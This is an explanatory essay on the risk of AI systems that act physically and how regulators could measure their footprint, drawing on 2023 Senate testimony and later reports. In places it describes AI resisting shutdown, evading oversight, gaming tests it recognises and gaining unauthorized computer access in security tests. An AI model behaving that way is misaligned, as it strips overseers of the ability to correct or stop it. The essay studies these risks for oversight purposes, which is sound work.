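# Long-term risk from AI systems that act in the physical world, and how regulators could monitor them

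## The 2023 Senate warning about AI that acts on the world

Long-term risk from AI in the physical world is the possibility that people lose the ability to correct or stop AI systems that can operate computers, drive vehicles, run laboratory equipment, move robots, or direct people who do physical work. Some AI developers and researchers think this danger grows as AI systems become able to do more of these things, and that governments should start monitoring it early. An early statement of this argument to a legislature came on 25 July 2023, when a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee heard from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, one of the founders of modern machine learning; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

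In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. Short-term risks, which already existed or would soon, were violations of privacy and copyright, bias, factual errors, and propaganda. Medium-term risks were two to three years away, when AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to use it for large-scale destruction, especially in biology. He gave no date for long-term risks, which concerned "where AI is ultimately going".

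The long-term class of risks depends on the difference between systems that talk and systems that act. Amodei wrote that most systems in 2023 were passive and merely conversed with users. As they gained autonomy and the "ability to directly manipulate the external world", people might find them increasingly hard to control. A system can have one of these properties without the other. One may run unattended for hours but change only text files, while another steers a crane under an operator who approves every movement. Amodei was worried about systems that had both. The results he had in mind ranged from misuse and catastrophic mistakes to a threat to humanity as a whole, which people in the field call existential risk.

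He hedged the claim ("may face increasing challenges") and offered no data for it. He did not say when the challenges might increase, though he told the senators that truly autonomous models might not be much more than two or three years away.

Amodei thought the long-term risks were at least potentially real, but too abstract and distant for policy to address directly. He argued that it was better to work on more imminent risks that "serve as practice for them". Accordingly, his spoken statement focused on the medium-term risks and singled out the misuse of biology.

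Oversight would consist largely of testing and auditing. Amodei compared the AI models of the near future to cars and airplanes, which are very useful but can kill people if they are badly designed. Developers would test each new model for safety at checkpoints during training and again before release, and legislation could make this compulsory. The tests would first cover misuse in biology, computer security and radiological materials. Later they could measure whether an autonomous system can escape control, and a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, was already trying to develop such tests. Amodei suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement agency, oversee the work. He also accepted that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially.

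How much of this practice would carry over to systems that act? The institutions probably would: inspectors, legal duties, a habit of testing before release. The tests themselves are another matter. An examiner can learn a good deal about a model's knowledge of pathogens by questioning it, but to learn what a system will do with a bank account or a robot arm, someone has to give it one, or a good imitation. Amodei conceded part of the difficulty. The science of testing AI was in its infancy, he wrote, and it was not easy to learn everything a system might do wrong without deploying it broadly. With a chatbot that means learning from bad answers, and with a system that acts it means learning from things the system has already done. (Looking back in 2026, Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it had been unclear how best to test for these risks, or what form they would take.)

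### AutoGPT

The hearing's one existing example of AI taking actions as well as producing text was AutoGPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023. AutoGPT is a program built around a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4. The user types in a goal, and the program has the model break it into smaller tasks. The program then works through the tasks with tools such as a web browser and a file manager, without waiting for the user between steps.

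Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked whether the law should require a "safety brake" for AI, meaning a way to terminate a system, and Amodei replied that this made a lot of sense. Blumenthal then asked how AutoGPT related to the idea. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Amodei said that people were commandeering chatbots that nobody had designed as agents, and that the results were not particularly effective yet. He saw no especially high danger for the time being, but he thought the program might be a taste of the long-term risks described in his testimony: "it tells us where we're going, and where we're going is quite concerning".

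The other two witnesses gave the same program, AutoGPT, more weight in their written testimony. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, cited it as a sign that it is fairly easy to turn a question-answering system into one that acts on the internet with no human in the loop, which in his view greatly increases the potential for harm. Russell, in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, explained that language models on their own struggled to devise complex plans because they had no memory beyond the text in front of them and did a fixed amount of processing before producing output. He warned against complacency about these weaknesses because many research groups were looking for ways around them, and gave AutoGPT as an example.

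AutoGPT was poor evidence of how capable agents would become, but it showed fairly clearly how small the step from chatbot to agent is, since it only required a wrapper around a model already on the market. A regulator who judges a model only by its behaviour in a chat window will miss what it can do with whatever other people later attach to it.

### Off-switches, recalls and incident reports

Russell wanted a compulsory off-switch. His written version, taken from guidelines by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US advocacy group, would require providers to build in a demonstrably effective way to terminate a system and any copies it has made of itself. Providers would also have to use the off-switch under certain conditions, such as when a system replicates itself. In his opening remarks, Russell added breaking into other computers to those conditions. The requirement to use the off-switch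 matters because a company has a strong incentive to delay shutting down a profitable product.

Russell also wanted recalls. A system that behaved unacceptably, whether by defaming a real person or by helping terrorists build a biological weapon, would come off the market immediately and stay off until the company could demonstrate that the failure would never happen again. He expected much of the benefit to come before any recall, because a company that could go out of business over one has a strong incentive to understand how its systems work, and he doubted that any government agency could match the industry's spending. Amodei supported recalls because, he said, testers would probably approve an unsafe system at least once, and perhaps repeatedly. Blumenthal had seen consumers ignore recall notices when he was a state attorney general, and he thought recalls would be worthless unless someone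 enforced them.

A bigger problem with both proposals, which the witnesses recognized, is that an off-switch or a recall works only if someone still controls the system. Amodei pointed out that a developer that runs a model on its own servers can alter it or cut off a user, but can do neither after an uncontrolled release. Russell called policing the spread of software essentially impossible. He proposed building the check into hardware instead, so that computers would refuse to run any program that lacked proof of its safety. He admitted that this would take a huge effort from governments, industry and users.

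Bengio listed "scope of action" among four factors that governments can influence, and suggested controlling and limiting what highly capable systems can do in the world, for example through the internet or specialised tools. Russell reported that many AI researchers favoured a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people. In its simplest form, he wrote, the rule would forbid computer control of any physical device whose purpose is to inflict physical harm. His civilian example was a door camera with a weapon to deter intruders. The rule would not cover an ordinary delivery robot or factory arm, however much damage it could do by accident.

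Blumenthal's own proposal, that AI companies be required to report alarming failures, met the least resistance. He noted that the Federal Aviation Administration collects accident and incident reports on aircraft, whereas an AI company that discovered an alarming failure had no duty to report it and no office to report it to. He asked whether the witnesses would favour a reporting requirement. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, they nodded, and Bengio said "Absolutely". Blumenthal then asked whether such a duty would inhibit innovation. Amodei replied that AI policy involves many important tradeoffs and he didn't think this was one of them. Russell added that a report has to come before a recall, which means that at least one of the stricter measures depends on reporting.

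All three witnesses had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and none of them thought the long-term danger was exaggerated. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of how large that danger is, but it is better evidence of how burdensome reporting would be, since Amodei ran a company that would have had to file the reports.

### From language models to loss of control

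The argument depends on a few terms that the witnesses mostly left unexplained. A *language model* describes how likely any sequence of words is. Russell's example was that "happy birthday" is far more common than "happy under", so a model given "happy" will predict "birthday". A model that uses only the previous word produces gibberish, while one that uses the previous three produces passable grammar but no coherent thought. The version of ChatGPT that Russell described used roughly the previous 3,000 words, and its output was very coherent. Further training, on conversations between paid participants and on people's rankings of possible answers, made it reply to questions, but its output was still text.

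Text becomes action when another program treats it as a command. If a model produces a line meaning "open this page" and the surrounding software opens the page, the two begin to form an *AI agent*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes along the way, and interact with its environment, all with little or no human oversight. An agent asked to arrange a trip might search for flights, compare them, fill in the forms and pay.

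An agent's *autonomy* is how much it does without a person approving each step. The user or the company that deploys the agent often sets this level. For example, the same travel-booking agent can ask before it pays or pay without asking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that an agent's reliability is difficult to evaluate as it gains autonomy and access to external tools, which is roughly the combination that worried Amodei in 2023.

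*Embodied AI* perceives and acts through a physical machine such as a robot, a vehicle or a drone. It is much older than chatbots. Russell traced autonomous mobile robots back to work on reasoning and planning that began in the 1960s, and mentioned a self-driving Mercedes that drove on the autobahn in 1987.

A *vision-language-action model* combines this older line of work with a language model. It takes in camera images and a plain-language instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and produces movements for a robot's arm and gripper. After each movement, the camera supplies a new image and the model produces the next movement. These models are appealing because a person can ask for a task in a sentence instead of programming the robot to do it. The same feature also gives general-purpose AI a fairly direct way to control motors and wheels.

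*Loss of control*, in plain words, is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio's example was a system that is pursuing some goal and concludes that it must not be turned off, because it cannot reach the goal if it is. When somebody reaches for the switch, there is a conflict. The formal definitions differ in how bad things have to get:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where getting control back is extremely costly or impossible.
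- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, speaks of humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies it as soon as developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour.

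If the maker of a warehouse robot cannot predict or steer it but can still unplug it, the maker has lost control under the last definition and arguably under the European one, but not under the first. Incident counts will therefore differ widely depending on the definition used. Differing definitions may also explain some of the disagreement about how likely loss of control is, but not all of it, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a single strict definition and still finds that expert opinion on the likelihood varies greatly.

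People can also lose control of AI without any conflict. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* adopts an existing distinction between active loss of control, where a system evades or opposes human oversight, and passive loss of control, where people hand important decisions to AI because they trust its judgment or because their competitors are doing the same. The 2023 Senate witnesses talked mainly about active loss of control.

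Since the hearing, AI agents have gone from weak experiments to a leading concern in risk management. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* described them as a rapidly growing source of risk, and those risks as a leading bottleneck to wider adoption. Its examples of what agents do are creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating tasks to other agents. It therefore describes a shift from conversation to action on computers, and is weaker evidence about machines that move.

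## What a physical footprint is and how it can be measured

An AI system's physical footprint is how much it can change the physical world, directly through machines or indirectly through infrastructure and people. Because the footprint depends on what a system can do, a robotaxi has one even if it has never hit anything. The footprint is the physical part of what Bengio called scope of action, which also covers effects that stay inside computers, such as a stolen password.

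Bengio defined his four factors, of which scope of action is the last, roughly as follows:

- Access: who can use or alter a powerful system, and under what rules and oversight.
- Misalignment: how far the system's behaviour departs from what its operators intend and what society accepts.
- Raw intellectual power: how well the system understands the world and makes plans, which depends on its algorithms, computing power and data.
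- Scope of action: how far the system can influence people, affect the world and cause harm, and how well society can prevent or limit that harm.

To illustrate the fourth factor, he compared an AI that controls powerful weapons with one that controls only a building's heating and air conditioning. The first AI doesn't have to be more intelligent than the second. A company could disconnect a model from its heating system and connect it to a chemical plant the same afternoon. The staff and the model's flaws and intelligence would stay the same, and only the model's scope of action would grow.

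Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, released in an early version on 27 August 2026, makes such connections easy. Forlini (2026), writing in Fortune, described it as the company's first venture into physical AI. The standard centres on a driver, which is software that translates between a computer and a device. The driver reduces the device to simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". It also produces a file that lists what the device can measure, what a user can adjust and which safety limits apply, so that an AI agent can operate equipment it has never encountered. According to Anthropic, the standard cuts the time laboratories need to connect their equipment from a typical weeks or months to hours or minutes. The standard works with any device that has a programmable interface, and with any company's model. Each new driver therefore lets existing models operate more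 equipment without retraining. So far only a first group of laboratories and manufacturers can use the standard, but Anthropic plans to make it open source.

A system's scope of action usually grows with its intellectual power, though it can also grow on its own. Bengio asked the senators to imagine a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account, and he doubted that anyone could rule out the possibility that it would pay or persuade people to act for it. A more intelligent system can do more with the same permissions, especially when it works through people, so a regulator can't stop its footprint from growing just by preventing new machines from being connected to it.

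Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, object that people use "more agentic" for at least four different changes: a stronger model, better software around it, a longer task, or access to an environment where more is at stake. A weak model may have broad credentials while a strong one has no authority to act. They therefore assess the whole arrangement: the model, the software that turns its output into actions, the environment, and the person or institution that delegated the task. A physical footprint is also a property of the whole arrangement. If one hospital uses a model to draft letters and another uses the same model to dispense drugs, the footprints are very different even though the model's test scores are identical.

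### Embodiment and autonomy

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of system. Classical robots, such as the jointed arms in factories, have bodies but lack the autonomy and reasoning of agentic AI. Many agentic systems have no body. (The paper counts chatbots and virtual assistants as agentic, which is looser than the usual definition.) Embodied AI combines a body with autonomy and reasoning, so the paper draws it as the overlap between the other two. It describes the name as partly a marketing technique to distinguish recent robots from older ones.

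A factory arm enters the overlap when someone replaces its fixed program with a model that decides how to move, and an agent does so when someone connects it to a robot.

The overlap is too small for measuring a footprint, though. Perlo and colleagues write that virtual AI can cause harm but "not directly in the physical world", which leaves open whether it can cause physical harm indirectly. OpenAI's model GPT-5 has directed experiments in an automated laboratory, as described below. The model had no body, and the laboratory's robots carried out instructions from elsewhere. Neither was embodied AI on its own, but together they did physical work for six months.

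### Four routes to physical effects

AI acts on the physical world most visibly through machines it controls, such as robots, cars and drones. Perlo and colleagues reported in 2025 that robots had recently unpacked groceries with little prior information about their surroundings. This modest feat required the software to choose movements for objects and places that nobody had programmed it to handle. They added that developers were only slowly pairing the new models with hardware good enough to make use of them.

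A second route is through infrastructure that an AI can reach over a network. Sometimes the owner grants access, as in Bengio's example of heating. In other cases the AI gets in without permission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. These incidents illustrate the first half of the route, getting into a computer. To have a physical effect, the AI also needs that computer to control equipment such as a pump, a valve or a circuit breaker. This route is hard to measure because the footprint depends on how other people have wired and secured their equipment.

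#### Laboratories and factories that take electronic orders

OpenAI describes a *cloud laboratory* as "an automated wet lab run remotely through software". *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how they connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to make a standard test protein more cheaply, using an extract of bacterial cells instead of living cells.

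GPT-5 proposed recipes for the mixture, and a program checked that the laboratory could physically carry them out. Ginkgo's software converted the recipes into instructions for the robots, which mixed the ingredients, incubated them and measured the protein. The results went back to GPT-5, which interpreted them and proposed the next batch. In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 different recipes. The cheapest one cost $422 per gram of protein, against $698 for the best previously published result.

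People still prepared the chemicals, loaded and unloaded the machines, and bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. Partway through, they also improved the cell extract and the DNA used in the reactions. The $422 figure comes from tests in small tubes, which staff ran by hand when they first retested the best recipes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a language model can direct a long series of physical experiments, but weaker evidence that it can do so without a skilled team nearby.

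Anthropic's hardware standard has produced similarly mixed results. QuEra, which builds quantum computers, gave an agent control over parts of a laser system, and the agent developed a controller that restores the laser's exact frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. At the drug company Genentech, Claude mistook errors caused by foam in protein samples for software bugs, and researchers had to explain the actual cause. Both results come from Anthropic's own announcement, so they are probably among the better ones.

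#### People whom an AI pays, instructs or persuades

In April 2026, an AI agent named Luna was in charge of Andon Market, a shop run by the San Francisco startup Andon Labs. The company gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also made mistakes with employees' schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna manages stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. Luna has no arms, so it relies on these attendants to put out the goods it chooses.

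Fortune (2026) reported that Luna had hired two full-time workers, whose legal employer is Andon Labs. The workers can therefore complain to a company, which a regulator can also inspect.

AI activity is much harder to measure on RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people for errands. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 of its listings that month and found that 99 (32.7%) had arrived through channels meant for software. This doesn't prove that an AI wrote them, because a person can use the same channels. The marketplace's labels didn't help identify AI posters, because it marked 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that had used a software channel.

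Three months later, YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 task listings, nearly all from the same site. Of these, 48.5% required the worker to act in the physical world. Only 72 labelled the requester as an agent or bot, and YeckehZaare warns that such labels come from users or platforms and can't establish who designed or supervised a task. More than half of the listings had already been cancelled. The two studies show that AI systems can use this route and that people advertise physical work on it, but not how much of this work any AI has ordered.

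In 2023, Bengio described a scenario that combines the last two routes. An autonomous system orders biological material online and hires people, who might not realise their role, to help assemble a pathogen. The laboratory and the shop had harmless purposes and companies supervising them, but in all three cases the AI needed no body.

### Five measurements

A regulator could describe a physical footprint with five measurements: the number of units, the force or energy of each unit, its autonomy, the share of units under one software supplier, and how much society depends on the units.

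A *unit* is one machine, instrument or person that acts on an AI's instructions. The count should cover units in use during a given period, not units produced or shipped. Registrations can mislead even more than production or shipment figures. RentAHuman, for example, has advertised more than 787,000 profiles on its website. Soon after the launch, Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* reported that over 160,000 people had signed up but only 81 AI agents were posting jobs.

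Even with a clear log, the regulator has to decide what to count. Smith and colleagues report 29,527 recipes for the Boston experiments, whereas OpenAI announced more than 36,000. Both numbers measure activity. A count of units would be the number of instruments that carried out the work, perhaps a few dozen.

*Force or energy per unit* is the maximum force that one unit can exert or the maximum energy it can release. For a moving machine, the energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 2,000-kilogram car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour has about 193,000 joules, nearly 3,000 times as much as a 60-kilogram humanoid robot walking at 1.5 metres per second, which has about 68 joules. For a machine that stays in one place, the regulator could record the maximum force of its arm or the energy that its valve or switch controls.

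This measurement does not work for laboratories. Each reaction in the Boston experiments had a volume of 20 microlitres, less than a drop of water, and whether such a small amount is dangerous depends on what it contains. Laboratories would need a hazard class for their materials instead.

A regulator could measure *autonomy* as the share of a system's physical actions that no person approved. Zhu and Cai describe a range that runs from recommending an action, through taking reversible actions with approval, to changing things directly. An operator's logs could show where a system falls in this range, though an employee who approves hundreds of actions an hour is probably not checking many of them. Capability tests don't measure autonomy. One common benchmark estimates the length of the tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a person. Zhu and Cai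 caution that this is not how long the AI can safely be left unattended.

The *share under one software supplier* indicates how many units a single fault could affect at once. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many machines fail together because they share software, a supplier or a network. If one company's software runs 60% of 10,000 delivery robots, a bad update could reach 6,000 of them. Counting brands is not enough to measure this risk, because a standard like Anthropic's puts the same layer of software on equipment from many manufacturers. For example, robot arms from three makers may share a driver, and a fault in that driver could affect all of them.

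*Dependence* is how much disruption would follow if all the units stopped. One measure is the fraction of a service that people could restore within, say, three days without the AI. Losing a few delivery robots would barely affect a town, but a hospital that had replaced its pharmacists with a dispensing machine would have trouble supplying drugs by the evening. Dependence is the hardest of the five measurements to take because nobody knows the answer for certain until the machines stop, though drills would help people estimate it.

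It is tempting to combine these into a single score. Multiplying the number of units by the energy of each and by the largest supplier's share gives a rough figure for the energy that one software fault could misdirect:

E(fault) = number of units × energy per unit × largest supplier's share

The formula gives 193 million joules for 1,000 of the cars above, all with the same software, and about 2 million for 100,000 of the humanoids, with 30% under the largest supplier. The smaller fleet scores almost a hundred times higher, so headlines about the number of robots can be a poor guide. But the formula also gives a pathogen laboratory a score close to zero. YeckehZaare had a related problem when scoring listings from 0 to 5 by how much they demand of a worker. The listings that scored 4 or 5 contained 154 different combinations of demands. A regulator would do better to publish the five measurements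 side by side.

### Hard cases

| Case | Part of an AI's physical footprint? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A caged factory arm that repeats a fixed program | No | It has great force, but no AI chooses its movements. If a model takes over the program, the answer becomes yes, and the cage limits the harm. |
| A thermostat | No, if it follows a fixed rule; unclear if it learns | It acts without approval, but switching on at 18 degrees is not AI. One supplier's learning software in a million homes would be a different matter. |
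| A chatbot that talks someone into an act | Unclear | The effect is physical and runs through a person, but there is no obvious unit to count and the person may have acted anyway. |
| A robotaxi fleet | Yes | The software drives heavy machines, often under one supplier, and all five measurements apply. |
| An agent that orders laboratory work | Yes | It directs instruments that it doesn't possess. Hazard class has to replace energy. |
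| A humanoid that a person steers remotely | Mostly no; unclear if software shares control | The person makes the decisions, but the operator may be able to hand them to a model later. |

It is unclear whether a smart thermostat counts as AI, because there is no sharp line between AI and ordinary automation. This may not matter much to a regulator, since a thermostat controls little energy either way. The regulator would still need to know whether very many of them depend on one supplier.

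Persuasion is a more serious difficulty. If a chatbot's advice counts whenever someone acts on it, every chatbot with users has an enormous footprint and the term becomes useless, but if advice never counts, the definition misses a system that manipulates people into doing what it can't do itself. A workable compromise is to count people as units when an AI pays them or assigns them tasks, since payments and assignments leave records, and to study persuasion separately. However, this would give an AI trying to avoid notice a reason to persuade people instead of hiring them.

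The remotely steered humanoid raises the question of whether to count what an AI does now or what it could do after a software update. Since the definition concerns what systems can do, a regulator could keep one total for machines under AI control today and another for machines that an operator could put under AI control without changing the hardware. The second total would include many robots that people now steer by hand. It could also rise suddenly, which is a reason to record it.

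While testing its hardware standard, Anthropic observed Claude adjust a laser, check the effect through a camera and repeat the process until it could align the beam. Claude then wrote a fixed script that aligns the laser with a single command, so the model no longer has to reason at each step. Once the script is running, the laser resembles the factory arm in its cage, except that an AI wrote the program. It seems reasonable to count the laser in the footprint for as long as the agent can rewrite or start the script, and to take it out when only people can. But a laboratory with hundreds of such scripts may not know which ones an agent can still rewrite or start.

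## Why greater physical reach could increase the danger

Amodei and Bengio warned the senators about AI that acts on the world, but neither set out the reasoning step by step. A fairly complete version has six premises:

1. People are giving AI systems more autonomy.
2. Developers cannot yet verify how a system will behave in new situations.
3. When a system acts directly, it no longer needs a person to carry out a harmful output, so nobody has the chance to refuse.
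4. Physical harm is often fast and irreversible.
5. Machines that share software can fail together.
6. The more people depend on the machines, the more it costs to switch them off.

The conclusion is that the worst plausible outcome grows with AI's physical footprint, even if each machine becomes safer. This could be true even if the average outcome improved, with robots reducing the number of injuries every year. Similarly, a town that replaces its wood stoves with power from an upstream dam has fewer fires but risks a bigger disaster if the dam fails.

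### 1. People are giving AI systems more autonomy

AI agents are rapidly becoming more common, while their developers' safety practices are still immature, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, doubt that this will carry over quickly to dangerous work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and to spread most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. A more complex tool, built by the medical software company Epic to predict sepsis, did well in internal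 tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

*AI as Normal Technology* contrasts AlphaZero, which learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. The cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because developers could not safely expand the cycle much from one round to the next. The forum post *AI is not normal technology* criticizes the essay but accepts its point that adoption is slow in safety-critical work.

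This is a strong argument that AI will gain physical reach slowly, but a weaker one that it won't gain it, because AI that takes thirty years to reach most warehouses still reaches them. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that regulation often enforces the limits on how fast AI spreads, so some of the slowness they observe is a result of oversight. They don't expect people to keep approving every action, because they think a system that requires this either leads people to approve actions without scrutiny or loses out to a less safe competitor. They would rely instead on audits, live monitoring and automatic limits. So they accept that autonomy will rise, but deny that people will therefore lose control.

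The analysis also excludes military AI. This is a large omission for a question about physical machines, because armies buy some machines to do harm.

### 2. Developers cannot yet verify behaviour in new situations

Bengio compared giving an AI a goal to writing a contract. No contract can list every circumstance, so the other party can follow its wording and still defeat its purpose. He told the senators that no one could guarantee that an AI system would do what its designers meant.

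Good tests would make up for some of this, but they have become harder to run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

Machines also have to operate in surroundings that keep changing. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that industry standards concentrate on hazards identified in advance and assume that a human supervises the vehicle. Without a driver, the software has to deal with whatever is on the street, including things that nobody listed. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, adds in his slides *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (2025) that a *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is safe, normally refers to a given operating environment, whereas conditions on a street keep changing.

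A long record of safe driving is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the software changes. In a message to a safety engineering mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Koopman noted that every software update could invalidate the driving experience gathered before it, and that updates may come weekly. A company with 100 million safe miles may have driven very few of them with the software now in its cars.

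But engineers have long made dangerous machines safe without predicting everything the machines would do, by verifying that their behaviour stays within limits. Narayanan and Kapoor list several such methods, including fail-safes that put a malfunctioning system into a safe state and circuit breakers that stop a system when it reaches a set threshold. In a later article, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that controlling AI in this way, without first giving it the right goals, doesn't seem particularly hard.

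Robotics has a mathematical version of the idea. One of the tools that Perlo and colleagues list for verifying robots is the *control barrier function*. Suppose a robot must stay at least one metre from people. Let *d* be its distance in metres from the nearest person, and let

h = d − 1

The robot is within its limit as long as h, its distance from a person minus one metre, is not negative. A simple rule is that h may never shrink faster than h metres per second. At three metres from a person, h is 2, so the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second. At one and a half metres, it may approach at only 0.5 metres per second, and at one metre it has to stop. If the sensors and brakes work, the rule keeps the robot within its limit whatever movement the AI model proposes, so the engineer doesn't have to understand the model. Koopman and Michael Wagner favour a similar approach in their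 slides for *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, which call machine-learned autonomy brittle and suggest using conventional safety software to monitor it while the vehicle runs.

The method needs a limit that sensors can measure and a safe state to fall back on. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table. The glass is about to fall and break, even though the robot has kept its distance from everyone. A robot that helps an elderly person out of bed can't keep its distance. Stopping is often a safe state for a car, but not on a railway crossing.

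Engineers' past success with other machines also depended on institutions that these machines mostly lack. In *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, Bauranov (2026) writes that the whole aviation industry learns from a plane crash, whereas robotaxis keep repeating the same dangerous manoeuvres. Agents that work through software are no better off. The review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) advises organisations that use agents for tasks such as controlling infrastructure to treat reliability as an open measurement problem, because a capable model isn't necessarily reliable. Engineers can probably make many of these machines safe, but their past success doesn't show that they have done it yet.

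### 3. Direct action removes the person in between

If a chatbot tells a technician to open the wrong valve, the technician may refuse or ask a colleague first. That human check is lost if the system operates the valve itself. The model may also refuse harmful requests less often, since AI agents are often more likely to comply with them than the same models running as chatbots, according to the Singapore Consensus.

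One can reply that people have always been a weak safeguard. Drivers fall asleep, and some people are willing accomplices. Bengio himself worried about military operators who follow a computer's recommendation even though it may be wrong. A well-built machine might reliably refuse orders that a frightened employee would obey.

That may well be true of a single machine and a single person, but the comparison changes when the same harmful instruction goes to many sites. Suppose the technicians are careless, and each has only a one in ten chance of noticing the problem and refusing. If 100 sites receive the instruction and the technicians decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. Somebody will almost certainly object, and can warn the sites that have not acted yet. A hundred copies of one program, however, may all make the same decision. Replacing the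 technicians with a single, more reliable program could therefore reduce the number of ordinary mistakes but remove the independent judgments that used to stop the large ones.

### 4. Physical harm is often fast and irreversible

Perlo and colleagues write that embodied AI can cause immediate physical damage more easily than purely virtual systems. If a remote supervisor needs a second and a half to react, a car moving at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 21 metres before the supervisor brakes. An injury such as a crushed hand also can't be undone the way a deleted database can be restored from a backup.

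Nagaraj and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board writing in a personal capacity, model this premise mathematically in the preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). Their model has a large group of AI agents, some of which can do something irreversible. Better detection doesn't reduce the harm, but preventing the action does, as does reducing the share of agents that a common fault could set off. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because it follows almost directly from their assumption that detection comes after the act.

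Sceptics can challenge that assumption, because physical action is usually slow, local and visible. A robot has to get within reach of people to hurt them, and they can see it coming, whereas a computer virus can spread to another continent before anyone notices. Narayanan and Kapoor add that accidents mostly harm people nearby, so governments have their own reasons to prevent them. Their example is nuclear power, where local safety fears caused a backlash that severely held the industry back in many countries.

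The sceptics are right about a single delivery robot on a pavement. People have time to detect a problem and act, and someone can pick the robot up.

Greater physical reach increases the danger when AI systems operate heavy machines near people, control infrastructure, or handle dangerous biology, but the claim is too broad for physical action in general. In a networked fleet, a bad command spreads at the speed of software, and the machines then do harm as fast as they can act, in every town at once. Laboratory work is slow, but a technician looking at a row of tubes can't see which one is dangerous, and a pathogen doesn't stay local.

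### 5. Machines that share software can fail together

Take 100,000 robots, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous fault on any given day. The expected number of faults in a year is

100,000 × 0.000001 × 365 = 36.5

If the faults are independent, there will be about 36 a year, usually one at a time. Five or more would happen on the same day about once in 36,000 years.

Now suppose that the fault lies in an update that every robot has installed. Each robot still has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given day, but either all of them fail or none do. Over a year, the chance that all 100,000 fail together is about 0.0365%. The average is still 36.5 failures a year (0.0365% of 100,000).

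| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of robots that fail in a year | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Chance of a year without a single failure | Practically zero | 99.96% |
| Average number that fail in the worst 0.1% of years | Just under 60 | 36,500 |

As the second row shows, over ten years the fleet with the shared fault has a better than 99% chance of a perfect record, while the other fleet has about 365 dangerous faults. A regulator who judged by accident statistics would wrongly conclude that the fleet with the shared fault is safer.

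The measure in the last row is similar to one financial regulators use called *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst cases. About 36.5% of the worst 0.1% of years contain the shared fault, so the average loss across those years is 36,500 robots. Independent faults average out as the fleet grows, but Nagaraj and Lee prove that a shared fault sets a minimum for this measure, as a proportion of the fleet, that adding more agents never lowers.

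Spare robots don't solve the problem either, because a common fault can disable all of them at once. In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a study of robots that would maintain data centres in space, a fleet is available 99.95% of the time if its robots fail independently. A 0.1% probability of a common fault lowers that to about 99.85%, which increases downtime from about four hours a year to roughly 13. Nearly nine of those hours remain however many robots the operator adds.

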